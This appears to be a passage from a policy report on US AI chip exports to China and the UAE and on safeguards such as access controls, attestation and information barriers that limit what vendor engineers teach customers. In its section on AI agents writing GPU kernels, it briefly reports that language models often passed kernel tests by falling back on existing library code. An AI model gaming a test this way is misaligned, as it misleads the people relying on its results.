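BIS justified the January rule by citing the national security benefits of American leadership in AI. Supporters of sales argue that Chinese developers who buy Nvidia's chips write their software for those chips, and would have to rewrite and test much of it to move to Huawei's. Revenue from the sales pays for American research instead of Huawei's, and Washington can threaten to cut off supplies later. Licensed exporters also have to tell BIS which companies will rent the chips and how the site screens them, information that American officials wouldn't get from a data centre full of Huawei processors.

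Vendor support can deepen or undermine this dependence. A customer that relies on Nvidia's engineers to make its training runs work will need them again when the next chip arrives, but one that learns to find bottlenecks itself can use that skill on Huawei's chips too. A government that allows chip sales in order to keep customers dependent should therefore prefer that the vendor fix problems without explaining how.

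Opponents reply that the chips relieve a shortage. They can do so even if every buyer keeps its promises, just as imported fuel could free Indian uranium. If each H200 does the work of two Huawei chips, a Chinese online retailer that runs its shop on 20,000 Huawei chips could buy 10,000 H200s, move the whole shop onto them, and sell the Huawei chips to a military contractor. The certification would remain true because the H200s would do only civilian work and no military user would have access to them. A condition on what buyers do with the chips they replace would address this, but the January rule has none.

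The threat to cut off supplies also has limits. India kept the skills it had learned from Canada, and American refusals encouraged it to build its own supercomputers. Washington has changed its chip rules repeatedly since 2022, which gives China good reason to develop its own chips however many H200s it can buy. A sudden cut-off would still hurt developers in the middle of long training programmes, who can't change hardware quickly, but the chips already in China would keep running for years.

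Both sides' arguments depend on the quality and supply of China's own chips. If Chinese developers have plenty of good domestic chips, as Nvidia says the military does, American sales add little to China's capabilities, but a threat to end them would also have little effect. If good chips are scarce, the threat is serious, but each shipment also helps China substantially. Supporters can answer that habit and software tie developers to Nvidia even when alternatives are available. That is plausible for a company with years of code written for Nvidia's chips, but much less so for a new military contractor that starts with Huawei's.

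Orders for Huawei's chips would give some indication of which side is right. If Chinese companies that receive H200s buy fewer Huawei chips than before, the American chips are replacing domestic ones, which strengthens the case for dependence. If they keep buying as many as Huawei can make, the H200s are adding to China's total supply of AI chips.

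## American-supplied data centres in the United Arab Emirates

In the United Arab Emirates (UAE), American suppliers negotiated both supply and safeguards with their main local partner, G42. G42 is an AI company that once relied on Chinese equipment. Its chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, is the country's national security adviser. In 2024 Microsoft and G42 agreed on rules for protecting American technology, and G42 has since set up a secure computing environment for American chips. The published terms cover customers, visitors and hardware, but none clearly limits what American engineers may teach or where the people they teach may later work.

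### G42's ties to China

In November 2023 the New York Times reported that US officials had pressed G42 to break with Chinese companies, including Huawei, which had provided its technology infrastructure. Fortune (2023) adds that the CIA had reportedly written a classified report on G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao. The Wire China traces Xiao's business links with China to 2015, when his earlier firm, Pegasus, opened a Beijing subsidiary. Pegasus signed an agreement with Huawei two years later.

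Within weeks of the Times report, G42 said it would drop its Chinese hardware suppliers. "We cannot work with both sides," Xiao told the Financial Times, as quoted by Fortune. G42 also gave up its investments in Chinese companies, but Axios' *Scoop* (2024) notes a Bloomberg report that a fund overseen by Sheikh Tahnoon, G42's chairman, took them over. Pentagon officials doubted that G42 would separate from China completely, according to a press report summarised by OODA Loop. Fortune (2024) reports that a White House adviser, Tarun Chhabra, nevertheless welcomed Microsoft's investment because it pushed out Huawei.

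The most serious allegation is that, before that investment, G42 technology reached Huawei and helped China extend the range of its air-to-air missiles. Middle East Eye's *UAE firm provided technology for China to upgrade missiles* relays a Financial Times report that US intelligence learned of the transfer in 2022 and that the technology included software for optimising a missile's flight. The report left open whether G42 knew of the military use, and the UAE may not have broken any law. G42 called the claims "false and defamatory", according to The Week's *UAE allegedly gave China the key PL-15 missile tech that Pakistan used against India* (2025), and the Foundation for Defense of Democracies described the transfer as unconfirmed.

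*American National Security for Sale*, a partisan staff report by Senate Banking Democrats, goes further and calls the software US technology. This matters because an American supplier's safeguards would not normally cover software G42 had written itself. If the allegation is true, it is a good reason to doubt G42's past handling of dual-use software, but it is not evidence about the data centres Microsoft and others have supplied since.

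There is no public evidence that skills, software or model weights have leaked from any of those data centres to an unmonitored programme. This is only mildly reassuring, because most of the capacity is new and the compliance records are secret.

### What Microsoft and G42 agreed

In April 2024 Microsoft (2024) announced that it would buy a minority stake in G42 for $1.5 billion and that its president, Brad Smith, would join G42's board. G42 would move its data platform and other essential infrastructure to Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, and the companies would develop products together. The deal also included support from both companies for a $1 billion fund to improve developers' AI skills in the UAE and the wider region.

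The safeguards are in a document called the Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement. Despite its name, the parties are the two companies, which consulted both governments. In a November 2025 account of its investment, Microsoft says the agreement holds both companies to US standards or better in areas including:

- cybersecurity and physical security;
- export controls and technology transfer;
- data protection and responsible AI;
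- "know your customer" checks.

The companies have published these headings but not the detailed terms. Microsoft and G42 executives described a few of the terms to Reuters in May 2024, in interviews carried in Free Malaysia Today's *Microsoft's UAE deal could transfer key US chips, AI tech abroad* (2024). G42 must establish who is using Microsoft's technology and must not let Chinese firms train models with it. Microsoft can impose financial penalties and enforce them through arbitration in London, so it does not depend on Emirati courts and could seize G42's assets in many countries.

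Smith also said a later phase might involve exporting model weights. One option for protecting them was a "vault within a vault", a physically separate part of a data centre with its own entry restrictions. He did not say the companies had adopted it.

"Technology transfer" is the agreement's heading most likely to cover engineering help, but if the agreement follows American export law, that heading probably excludes most advice on tuning. The penalties are also easier to enforce against a forbidden customer, whose account leaves records, than against an engineer who reuses a good configuration elsewhere. Microsoft would have to bring the case against a company it partly owns.

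The US government added its own conditions when it licensed chips for a Microsoft-operated site in 2024. Axios' sources said Microsoft had to keep out personnel from countries under a US arms embargo, including China, and anyone on the US export blacklist. The ban also covered people working for any organisation headquartered in China. Nobody could use the site to train models for people from the embargoed countries.

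These conditions depend on a person's current employer, so an engineer who left to join a Chinese company would lose only the right to enter.

### The regulated technology environment

G42 keeps advanced American chips in what it calls its Regulated Technology Environment, which it says combines physical and software access controls, personnel screening, continuous logging and "segregation mechanisms". It says the controls follow the principles of NIST SP 800-53, a US government catalogue of security measures. For departing staff, that catalogue includes cancelling their access, recovering equipment and holding an exit interview. These steps protect passwords and documents, but staff still take their skills with them.

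If G42 separates only the machines, the same engineer could apply what they learn tuning a regulated cluster to an unregulated one. If it also separates the staff, that knowledge would spread only when someone changes jobs or talks to a colleague. G42's public description doesn't make clear whether it separates staff. TradeArabia reports the company's statement that the environment was approved under Commerce Department guidelines, but the detailed rules are not public.

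In February 2026 G42 announced plans for two further checks, neither of which was working yet. One would verify where the regulated chips are, and the other would use cryptography to track what the clusters compute, down to individual tokens. These checks would help to catch a missing chip or an unauthorised training run, but they would not record what a visiting engineer explained.

Senate Banking Democrats object that G42 is helping to define the standards that its own future chip purchases depend on. G42 says it works under the guidance of both governments. If the standards were public, outsiders could easily test the objection by comparing them with what American officials normally require.

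### Chips, sites and operators

Under a preliminary agreement of May 2025, the UAE could buy up to 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year. According to Middle East Eye, 400,000 of these would go to data centres and projects managed by American companies and 100,000 directly to G42. American companies received the first licences.

| Date | Who may receive the chips | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2025 | Microsoft | Equivalent of 21,500 Nvidia A100s |
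| September 2025 | Microsoft | Equivalent of another 60,400 A100s |
| October 2025 | American customers, including Oracle | Several billion dollars' worth |
| November 2025 | G42 | Up to 35,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips |
| July 2026 | G42, its cloud arm Core42 and eight US companies | No licence needed |

The October figure comes from Bloomberg's *Trump Team Approves Nvidia Chip Sales for US Projects in UAE* (2025). Pietsch (2025) reports in *Nvidia Chip Sales to G42, Humain Approved by Commerce Department* that G42's November approval depended on "rigorous security and reporting requirements". BIS said it would monitor compliance, but the public statement did not give details of the requirements.

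The wait gave G42 a strong reason to accept safeguards. A few days before the approval, Smith told Semafor that G42 would be more likely to get a licence as Washington learned more about the steps the company had taken (*Microsoft says UAE AI chip approval 'first step' for Emirati access*, 2025).

The July 2026 rule changed that bargain. *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment to the UAE* (Freifeld, 2026) reports that the Emirati government can now also get advanced chips without a licence. *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026) reports that Senator Elizabeth Warren wanted the Commerce Secretary to testify about the security risks. Officials usually attach conditions to individual licences, so licence-free sales give them fewer chances to limit vendor support. The separate November rule covers Chinese companies' use of chips abroad.

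G42 and Core42 will lose their new status on 6 April 2027 unless they become US companies or BIS renews it. EnterpriseAM's *Will G42 become a US company?* (2026) found that export-control experts didn't know what becoming a US company would involve. It might mean incorporating in an American state, selling a majority stake, or putting the most sensitive units under US control with a separate board. An American G42 would probably count as a US person, so section 744.6, the rule on American support, would cover its services.

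Much of the planned capacity did not yet exist in late 2026. G42 is leading a 5-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi, whose first phase is a 1-gigawatt cluster called Stargate UAE. The partners originally planned for G42 to build the cluster and for OpenAI and Oracle to operate it. In February 2026 Xiao said the UAE would be able to add 200 to 500 megawatts every quarter by the summer (Saseendran, 2026, *UAE unveils world's largest AI chip with 4 trillion transistors*). But in late October *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (Zanon, 2026) still described the first 200 megawatts as expected that year. Microsoft's data centres are therefore a better guide than Stargate UAE to how American-run sites work in practice.

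After Iranian attacks on Gulf data centres, officials were also considering spreading the campus across the country, according to The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), although G42 said work was going as planned. Facilities for the most sensitive data, including the military's, might be built inside mountains. A dispersed network would need more trained operators and give inspectors more sites to check, and its staff could move between civilian and military sites without changing employer.

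### When the American company runs the machines

If Microsoft's own staff repair and tune the machines, customers see the results without seeing how the cluster is set up. This prevents most copying of software and settings and gives customers little practice in diagnosing faults.

The people running the machines can still change jobs and take their knowledge with them. Microsoft had almost 1,000 employees and related staff in the UAE in November 2025, nearly 100 of them engineers, and it had opened an engineering centre in Abu Dhabi to attract more. One of those engineers could leave for G42 or for a company with Chinese partners. No published term requires Microsoft to report such a move or the engineer to wait before making it. Microsoft's employment contracts might restrict such moves, but they are private. The number of people who could take this knowledge elsewhere is fairly small.

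Joint research can teach outsiders to train models even if they never enter the data centre. Microsoft's AI for Good Lab in Abu Dhabi employs researchers who specialise in large models and in post-training, the stage that adapts a model after its main training run. They work with universities, start-ups and local businesses, and Microsoft gives these partners computing time. The lab's useful work has included helping researchers train language models for countries including Malawi and Kenya.

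Having a vendor operate a data centre does not limit what its customers do with the machines and staff they no longer need. The UAE's largest bank agreed in 2024 to move its data centre and workloads to Azure, and a move like this can free local machines and engineers for other projects. Similarly, G42 has promised to remove Huawei equipment, but the promise doesn't determine who will use that equipment next.

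Models trained at the site can also leave it. An Emirati customer could train a model on rented chips and publish the weights, and no published term clearly forbids this. A Chinese developer could then download a model that it would not have been allowed to train there.

### When local staff run the machines

G42 staff who run their own clusters have to learn how to find a slow kernel, place a job and recover from a failed run. People, diagnostic methods, software and settings could then all leave the site. The regulated environment can stop staff from copying files, but not from reusing a method elsewhere. Freed resources and exported weights are as hard to control as they are at a Microsoft site.

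Local operators also need more outside help, at least at first. In November 2026 the UAE government's head of cyber security, Mohamed Al Kuwaiti, said protection had to reach "every vendor with remote access", according to Khaleej Times' *UAE's AI build-out depends on a united approach to power, security and architecture* (2026). He was worried that vendors could be a security risk to the data centres. Recording the vendors' remote sessions would address that worry and could also show what they had taught the staff.

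Emirati companies can also learn from American partners in the United States, and controls on data centres in Abu Dhabi don't cover what they learn there. G42 trained Jais, its Arabic and English language model, in US data centres with the American chipmaker Cerebras. Saseendran's report in Gulf News describes a giant Cerebras chip as "co-developed" by G42, which could mean anything from shared design work to funding and testing. Core42 is expanding a site in New York from 18 to 60 megawatts, according to EnterpriseAM's *A chip deadline and a war will test how much of its AI buildout the Gulf controls* (2026).

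Local developers can use such lessons immediately. Besides Jais, a university in Abu Dhabi has built the K2 Think model. The state oil company's ENERGYai system uses a 70-billion-parameter model, according to UA.News' *From Oil to Artificial Intelligence* (2026). If a G42 engineer who has tuned a regulated cluster later helps with one of these models, that is indirect capability transfer as defined here, although the US government might not object to it.

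Transfer to China would worry Washington more and could be much larger in scale. Suppose vendors tune G42's 35,000 licensed chips, and Chinese programmes have 880,000 comparable ones, the number US officials approved for Chinese buyers by May 2026. By the earlier formula, the leak would exceed the intended benefit if more than about 4% of the gain carried over. The true threshold is higher because Blackwell chips are more powerful than those approved for China. However, DeepSeek's engineers could probably teach G42's more about tuning than they would learn from them. Chinese developers have more to gain from access to the chips or to good model weights, which the published terms at least partly address.

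### The Emirati aim of expertise

The UAE wants to build AI as well as buy it. Its AI minister, Omar Al Olama, said in January 2026 that the country was keen to help other nations with AI of their own (Cabral, 2026, *Stargate UAE data centre to cost more than $30bn, AI minister says*). Microsoft has promised to train a million people in the UAE by the end of 2027, including 120,000 government employees. Most of them will presumably learn to use AI tools, not to run a cluster, but Microsoft also says that building "AI talent and know-how" is essential to the Emirati vision.

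A strict firewall would defeat that purpose. If American engineers had to fix problems without explaining them, or trained staff could not move to other Emirati projects, the UAE would have expensive data centres that it could not run alone. It would have more reason to turn to China for help. Smith warned in 2025 that overly restrictive chip controls could push allies towards Chinese technology. His warning is self-interested, since Microsoft sells the American alternative, but it is believable because G42's infrastructure previously included Huawei technology.

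The published terms fit a narrower aim of letting Emiratis learn while keeping Chinese organisations out. They provide for checks on who enters a site and who uses its chips, but do not address what engineers do after they are trained. BIS could ask G42 for a commitment about its engineers' later work before renewing the company's status in April 2027, by which time some of them may have been running the chips for a year.

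## Access controls and information barriers for vendor support

The published terms for American chips in China and the UAE hardly limit what a vendor's engineers may teach. A licensing authority or a cautious vendor could add limits in two ways. Access controls limit who may see, enter, use or change a system, and when. Information barriers let someone complete a task without learning the information behind it. Engineers already use most of the necessary methods for other purposes, such as maintaining government computers and inspecting nuclear warheads. There is no public record of anyone combining them to stop indirect capability transfer from an AI site, so any estimate of their effect there is an inference.

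### Six kinds of support

The right control depends on what the customer's staff can learn from the support and reuse. The table ranks types of support from least to most reusable skill taught. The ranking is a judgement based on how engineers do the work, because skill is hard to measure directly.

| Support | What can leave the site | Control that fits |
|---|---|---|
| Replacing hardware | How to swap a part; the spare parts themselves | Vendor's staff do the swap and count parts in and out |
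| Updating software | Files and settings that anyone can copy | Compiled, encrypted packages tied to approved machines |
| Diagnosing faults | A way of narrowing down causes | A sealed tool that names the faulty machine and little else |
| Tuning performance | Settings, fast kernels and the habit of looking for bottlenecks | Vendor tunes on its own cluster and sends finished code |
| Advising on model and training design | Ideas that work on any maker's chips | A separate licence, or no advice |
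| Teaching staff | People who can do all of the above | A narrow syllabus, a list of students and limits on their later work |

Installing an update teaches people very little, but the update can still be valuable. Nvidia's 2024 updates made the same 128 chips 57% faster. It is therefore more important to prevent updates from being copied than to limit what people learn from installing them.

Diagnosis often ends with identifying one broken machine, which is of no use at other sites. Tuning ranks as a higher risk because the same changes may help every similar cluster. In practice the two overlap. For example, an engineer who finds that chips are waiting for the network has diagnosed a fault and also learned much of what is needed to tune the run.

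Design advice is even more portable, because a design like DeepSeek-V3's reduces the computing needed on any maker's chips. An engineer can also pass on a useful idea in a sentence, without sending a file or visiting a site. Technical controls can't catch that, so the main decision is whether to give the advice at all.

A vendor can make training less risky by limiting what it covers. Operators can learn to restart a failed job and recognise a bad cable without learning to use a profiler, the tool that times each part of a program. Such limited training would disappoint a customer that wants to run its own data centres, as the UAE does.

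### Controls on people and sessions

The simplest access control is a list of names. The vendor names the engineers who may answer the site's requests, and the customer names the few people who may talk to those engineers. The customer's list matters more because, if five people deal with the vendor instead of fifty, a licensing authority can realistically ask where they work now and again a year later. The authority could also keep anyone who works on an unmonitored cluster off the list, though the five may still talk to colleagues who do.

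*Least privilege* means giving each person only the access a task requires. An engineer replacing a network card needs to take one machine out of service and run a hardware test, but does not need to read the customer's training code. The customer's operators need to start and stop jobs, which they can do without the vendor's source code or the profiler's output.

Credentials can also expire. A digital key issued for one request might open twelve machines for four hours and then stop working. This prevents an engineer from returning through a forgotten account to give extra help, but people keep what they learned during the four hours.

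Microsoft's work for the US Defense Department shows how supervised remote sessions can go wrong. The department required US citizens or permanent residents to handle its sensitive data, but many of Microsoft's engineers were abroad, including some in China. In 2025 the investigative news organisation ProPublica revealed that Microsoft worked around this rule by using "digital escorts". An engineer in China filed a request, and an American escort with a security clearance accepted it and met the engineer online. The engineer briefly described the job and sent commands, which the escort pasted into the government's system. One contractor's team of about 50 escorts handled hundreds of these exchanges a month.

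Many escorts could not judge the commands they were pasting. One said they "really can't tell" whether a command is malicious. A former Microsoft engineer who had worked on the system agreed that a harmful script with an innocent name would get past them. But he thought the possible damage was limited, and pointed out that the arrangement at least provided a recording and a witness.

In September 2025 the Defense Department banned China-based staff from the work and required escorts to be technically qualified in the system they supervise. ProPublica reports that companies must also log who took part, which commands they ran and which settings they changed.

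Those escorts protected a customer's data from the vendor's engineers, whereas an AI firewall has to keep the customer from acquiring the vendor's skills. If the customer's best engineer supervises the session, they can learn from every command. Someone who doesn't understand the commands won't learn from them, but also won't notice when the vendor's engineer gives more help than the licence allows. The best supervisor would understand the commands and have no connection with the customer's other work, like the government monitors at foreign satellite launches. Such people are scarce, and the customer might well try to hire them. Someone other than the customer should also keep the log, since a full record of a tuning session could teach the customer much of what the vendor's engineer knows about tuning.

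### Software that runs only on approved machines

Controls on people don't stop anyone from copying a file. Vendors can partly address this by delivering compiled software. Source code includes names and comments that explain what it does, and a compiler turns it into machine instructions that are much harder to follow. Nvidia already supplies some of its fastest code this way in cuDNN, a library that customers can download and run without seeing most of the source.

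A compiled file will still run on any similar chip, however. *Remote attestation* can tie it to particular machines. *Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs* (2025) explains that Nvidia's H100 lets only verified firmware and software start the chip, and can then give an outside system cryptographic proof of its state. A vendor could use that proof as follows:

1. The chip's maker builds a secret key into each processor.
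2. When a machine starts, the hardware calculates a fingerprint of the software it is loading and signs the fingerprint with the key.
3. The vendor's server checks that the signature comes from a genuine processor on the licensed site's list, and that the fingerprint matches approved software.
4. The server then releases a second key, which decrypts the vendor's package.

From then on, a protected area called a trusted execution environment should let the machine's operator run the package without reading it. Cloud customers normally use this technology, known as confidential computing, to hide their data from the company that owns the machines. Here the vendor would use it to hide its code from the customer.

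Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, measured how much confidential computing slows AI work by running the same jobs with it on and off. With well-configured software, answering users' requests slowed by only about 1–3%. Training on eight chips took about 10–13% longer, because the chips had to encrypt everything they sent one another. It took 24% longer with eight-bit arithmetic, which DeepSeek used for much of V3's training. If a vendor's tuning made a run 25% faster, a 13% increase in running time would reduce the gain to about 11%, and a 24% increase would reduce it to less than 1%.

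A larger run would probably slow down more, because the protection stops the chips from exchanging data directly with the network card, so traffic between machines has to go through the main processors. Asad and Grunseid used a single machine and did not measure this effect. They expect a new hardware standard to allow the direct exchange, but their system did not yet support it. For now, the protection is better suited to running finished models than to the large training runs that worry governments most.

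Confidential mode also disables GPU profiling, because detailed timings can reveal secrets. Neither the customer's staff nor the vendor's engineers can then use the profiler to see which kernels are slow. The vendor would have to reproduce the job on its own cluster, tune it there and send the result.

The protection also varies by chip. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) reports that the H100 encrypts traffic between the main processor and the GPU, but leaves the GPU's memory and its links to other GPUs unprotected. The H200s that US officials now license for China belong to the same Hopper generation and presumably share the weakness. Nvidia's next generation, Blackwell, which G42 has a licence to buy, encrypts both the memory and the links.

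Attestation is weakest against whoever houses the machines. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (October 2025) confirmed that researchers had read encrypted data by attaching a device to the connection between a server's processor and its memory. AMD planned no fix because its technology was not designed to stop physical attacks. Researchers have also extracted attestation keys and run GPU jobs outside the protected environment while still passing Nvidia's checks. A state laboratory that houses its own machines might be more willing to try this than a commercial cloud company, which could lose its licence.

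Outsiders can't easily judge how strong Nvidia's protection is. Asad and Grunseid, who work at Confidential.ai, assumed it was secure and measured only its price. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025) examined the security and found that most of the components were closed. A regulator that relied on attestation would therefore be relying on Nvidia, the company whose engineers it wanted to restrict.

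### Separate teams inside the vendor

A vendor can also limit what its support staff know. One team deals with the customer, while another, which never meets the customer, writes the chip code and tests unreleased methods. The support team passes on a written description of the fault, and the developers return a finished package. A support engineer who has never seen a kernel's source code can't explain it to a customer, even under pressure. The separation also protects the customer, because the developers don't need to know whose run they are repairing.

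This makes difficult faults slower to fix. The former Microsoft engineer told ProPublica that when the underlying cloud services failed, only the people who worked on them knew how to repair them. The worst faults in large training runs are probably similar. A support team that has to relay every question will lose time and some of the detail.

Even with separate teams, improvements can also reach the unmonitored programme through the vendor's ordinary products. If developers fixing a slow run at a monitored site discover a change that would speed up every large cluster, they will put it in the next public release, which the unmonitored programme can download. Few vendors would agree to prevent this by withholding the improvement from all their other customers. An authority could reasonably tolerate public releases, since rivals gain from them too, and concentrate on help that would reach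 only one customer.

### Yes-or-no devices

From 1996 to 2002 the United States, Russia and the IAEA worked on the Trilateral Initiative, a plan to let the agency check plutonium from weapons programmes. Ordinary measurements would have revealed classified details to the inspectors, so the three parties tried to build an information barrier into the measuring equipment.

*Attribute Verification Systems with Information Barriers for Classified Forms of Plutonium* (Langner, Hsue and colleagues, 2001) describes a proposed system of neutron and gamma-ray detectors connected to computers in shielded cabinets. The computers check whether an item contains plutonium, whether the ratio of plutonium-240 to plutonium-239 is below 0.1, and whether the mass exceeds an agreed threshold. Inspectors see only yes or no. The computers have no hard drives and keep the measurements in memory that is erased when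 the power goes off. If anyone breaks into the system during a secret measurement, a "security watchdog" cuts the power.

Both sides have to trust the machine, so inspectors can test it in an open mode on material that isn't secret and look at the raw data. At one American demonstration, a Russian delegation chose a sample that the machine had already measured in open mode and watched it measure the sample again in secure mode to see whether the answers agreed. *Results and Lessons from the Trilateral Initiative*, from VCDNP, a disarmament research centre in Vienna, counts the method among the project's most important results, but the project ended before inspectors could use it.

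The United Kingdom and Norway tried to build trust by designing a device together. UK-Norway Initiative (2010) describes a field test of two prototypes in June 2009 at a mock weapons site in Norway. In 2012 the partners measured real plutonium at Dounreay in Scotland. Their device checks only whether the ratio of two forms of plutonium passes a threshold. Norway and the United Kingdom's *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015) still describes it as a research tool, partly because the partners had not settled how to interpret its results for an unknown object outside a laboratory.

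A similar device could answer yes-or-no questions at an AI site. A sealed program could test every machine and report only which ones had failed, without revealing the vendor's tests to the customer or the customer's model to the vendor.

The comparison fails because inspectors need only a reliable yes, whereas a customer needs a working fix. A customer told only that its network settings are wrong still has a stalled training run. The vendor has to supply a change, and that change reveals something about the problem.

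Langner and colleagues, who built the plutonium device, report that two prototypes developed intermittent faults that appeared only in secure mode. Technicians spent a long time looking for the causes because the barrier hid the information they needed. The team suggested giving the host country private access to error codes so that somebody could repair the machine.

Repeated use also weakens a barrier. One yes-or-no answer can at best halve the number of possibilities, but twenty answers can pick out one possibility in about a million (2²⁰). Inspectors under the Trilateral Initiative would have had only three agreed answers about each item, but a customer could query a support tool hundreds of times, changing one setting each time, until the customer's engineers worked out what the tool checks. The vendor would therefore need to limit the number of queries.

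Some hardware faults are an exception, because the customer can fix them using the verdict alone. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (2025) describes how the Chinese company behind TikTok handles training runs that hang. Its system compares what the programs on each machine were doing when the run stopped. Healthy machines usually look alike, so the system removes those that differ, and perhaps a few more than necessary, then restarts the run without establishing the cause. A vendor could likewise tell a customer to remove machines 14 to 17, and the customer would learn almost nothing else.

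### From fault log to fix

Suppose a model's training run on 8,192 chips stops at a licensed site. No chip has reported an error, but all of them are waiting for something.

At a hypothetical site, the vendor's monitoring software has been recording every exchange of data between the chips. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (2026) describes a tool that collects such records every 5 to 20 seconds without slowing the training run. At the site, a filter removes the model's name, the sizes of its layers and any text from the log. An independent reviewer then checks what remains and forwards it to the vendor's support team.

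The team's software works out which exchanges are waiting for others, finds the one blocking the whole run and traces it to a single machine. The published tool does this in under five seconds, even for 32,000 GPUs. The customer removes that machine and restarts from the last saved copy. Most requests might end there, but three hours later the run stops again on a different machine, so a broken part is unlikely to be the cause.

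The support team now writes the developers a one-page description of the fault that doesn't name the customer. A developer reproduces the fault on the vendor's own cluster, with the profiler on. She finds that some chips start two exchanges in the opposite order from the rest, so each group waits for the other indefinitely. She corrects the communication software. She also notices that larger messages would make the run 8% faster, and includes that change in the package.

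The reviewer sends the package back because the site's licence allows repairs but not tuning. The developer removes the 8% improvement, and the reviewer approves the fix. The vendor delivers it compiled and encrypted, with a note saying only that it fixes a hang. Each machine authenticates and receives the decryption key, and the run resumes.

| Party | What it has learned |
|---|---|
| Customer's operators | Removing a machine did not help, but new communication software did |
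| Vendor's support team | The size of the cluster and the pattern of its traffic |
| Vendor's developers | The cause of the fault, but not whose run it stopped |
| Independent reviewer | The fault, the correction and the rejected improvement |
| Licensing authority | When the site received help, from whom and of what kind |

The operators have learned much less than they would have by sitting next to the developer. The unmonitored programme may still get the fix, because a responsible vendor would correct the same fault for all its customers. In this case the firewall keeps the method of diagnosis and the 8% improvement from the programme, but not the fix.

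The protection slows repairs. If an engineer with full access could have solved the problem in 6 hours, and the separate teams and reviews took 30, the site would lose another 24 hours on 8,192 chips. That is about 197,000 chip-hours, or about 7% of the total that DeepSeek reported for V3's final training run. Automation could shorten the delay. *CCL-D* (2026) reports that traditional methods often take hours or days to find the cause of slow or hung communication, but that its tool, used for a year on a 4,000-GPU cluster, located the affected chips within 6 minutes. The reviews would then be the slowest part, so a licensing authority could approve routine steps in advance, such as removing a suspect machine.

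Delay can also undermine the firewall. Engineers who expect to wait a day will try to find the fault themselves, and if they succeed, they will gain the skill the vendor was withholding. Indian engineers had a similar reason to teach themselves when policy disputes held up Canadian repairs at Rajasthan.

### What still gets out

The operators will remember that the communication software caused the problem, and they will suspect it sooner if a run hangs at another site. This one request gives them a small gain, but a support contract might involve hundreds of requests.

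Users can also study what the vendor delivers. An engineer can compare the old and new versions of an unencrypted program to see which instructions changed, and can often guess why. Encryption prevents this unless someone breaks it, but users can still measure how fast the software runs.

An AI system may be able to write a replacement for a sealed kernel by running it, without seeing its code. In *JustGoal*, researchers told an AI agent to time an existing kernel and write one at least 1.2 times as fast without looking at the original code. The agent could run the original to check its own kernel's output. A customer could do much the same with a sealed kernel if it knew what operation the kernel performed.

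Much of what a vendor might withhold about diagnosis is already public. Published papers describe ByteDance's method and the tools for tracing hung runs, so a capable programme could build its own versions. That would take some work, since engineers deliberately caused about 1,500 failures to test the tool for very large clusters. Withholding the method from ByteDance would probably achieve very little, but it might delay a smaller programme with no such system for months.

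### AI systems that write chip code

Vendor help is useful partly because kernel experts have been scarce. During 2026, AI agents (language models that write, run and revise code by themselves) became much better at kernel work.

In March *CUDA Agent* (2026) described language models as still uncompetitive with torch.compile, a widely used tool that automatically speeds up AI programs. But a model the researchers trained for the task beat torch.compile on every problem in the first two levels of a standard test and on 92% of those in the third. By August agents had written, debugged and tuned a set of kernels for Nvidia's B200 without any hand-written kernel code, though they did have a short collection of optimisation techniques from the researchers (*Agentic Kernel Optimization*, 2026). In October JustGoal's agents, which had no such collection, beat human-maintained libraries on 8 of 10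 operations. They were slower on the other two, reaching only 77% of the library's speed on one of them, the forward pass of attention.

*Ask, Don't Equip* (November 2026) reports better results on attention. Its agent's kernels beat the standard open-source versions in 135 of 182 test cases on Hopper chips and 98 of 124 on Blackwell. They beat the fastest available software, including Nvidia's cuDNN, in 121 cases on Hopper but only 63 on Blackwell, about half. Nvidia's engineers therefore still know things about the newest chips that agents don't reliably rediscover. But customers can download cuDNN without the engineers' help, so withholding personal support would not deprive them of that speed.

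Models did worse in tests closer to commercial use. *Are LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Production-Ready?* (2026) tested them on 30 operations from real systems serving users. In July the best unaided model reached only about 10% of the speed the hardware allowed, and models often passed the tests by falling back on existing library code. The researchers then built an agent with 298 files of reference kernels and 244 documents on optimisation. In a case study, its kernels matched or beat hand-tuned ones. In *Harness Engineering for LLM-Driven GPU Kernel Generation*, Shui, Ma and colleagues (2026) found that agents under expert direction at the Chinese company Baidu produced faster kernels than agents working alone.

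If those results hold, AI could make a vendor's written guidance more valuable, because an agent can apply one document to hundreds of kernels. The vendor would then have to restrict access to its manuals as carefully as access to its engineers. But JustGoal reports that expert knowledge and ready-made workflows brought no consistent benefit when an agent using Anthropic's Fable 5.1 optimised a kernel for one input size at a time. A full set of expert tools still helped when the kernel had to handle every size, which is closer to what a working system needs. The tests used different tasks and models, so the comparison isn't conclusive, but better models may well need less guidance.

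The value of withholding help also depends on whether an unmonitored programme can use the best models. JustGoal's researchers were mostly at Tsinghua University and the Chinese company ModelBest, and they used American models. If an unmonitored programme has similar access, stopping a vendor's engineer from writing it a kernel achieves little. A programme limited to openly available models would lose more, because those models did much worse than a frontier model in tests by Agarwal and colleagues.

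None of these experiments tested whether an agent could arrange a job across thousands of chips or find out why some chips were waiting for others. In the first section's example, the vendor's 25% speed-up gave the unmonitored programme the equivalent of 6,000 chips. If a fifth of that gain had come from better kernels that an agent could have written anyway, the vendor's contribution would still equal 4,800 chips. Managing large clusters is harder to practise elsewhere than writing kernels, because few programmes have thousands of chips to experiment on. A firewall would therefore do more good by restricting lessons about job placement and network traffic than by hiding individual kernels.

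## What audits could and could not detect

Auditors of vendor support could try to determine whether the vendor and the customer followed the rules, whether know-how left the site, and whether an unmonitored programme gained from it. Each question is harder to answer than the one before. To check compliance, auditors need records that the vendor and the monitored site can keep. To find out whether know-how left, they have to follow people and files to places they may have no right to enter. To measure a gain, they need to know how well the unmonitored programme is doing and how well it would have done without that know-how.

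A site can comply with the rules and still leak knowledge to an unmonitored programme. Even a perfect compliance audit at Rajasthan would have missed the knowledge that India's engineers took to Madras. A breach of the rules can also be harmless, as when an engineer explains a fix that the unmonitored programme already had.

### Checking whether people followed the rules

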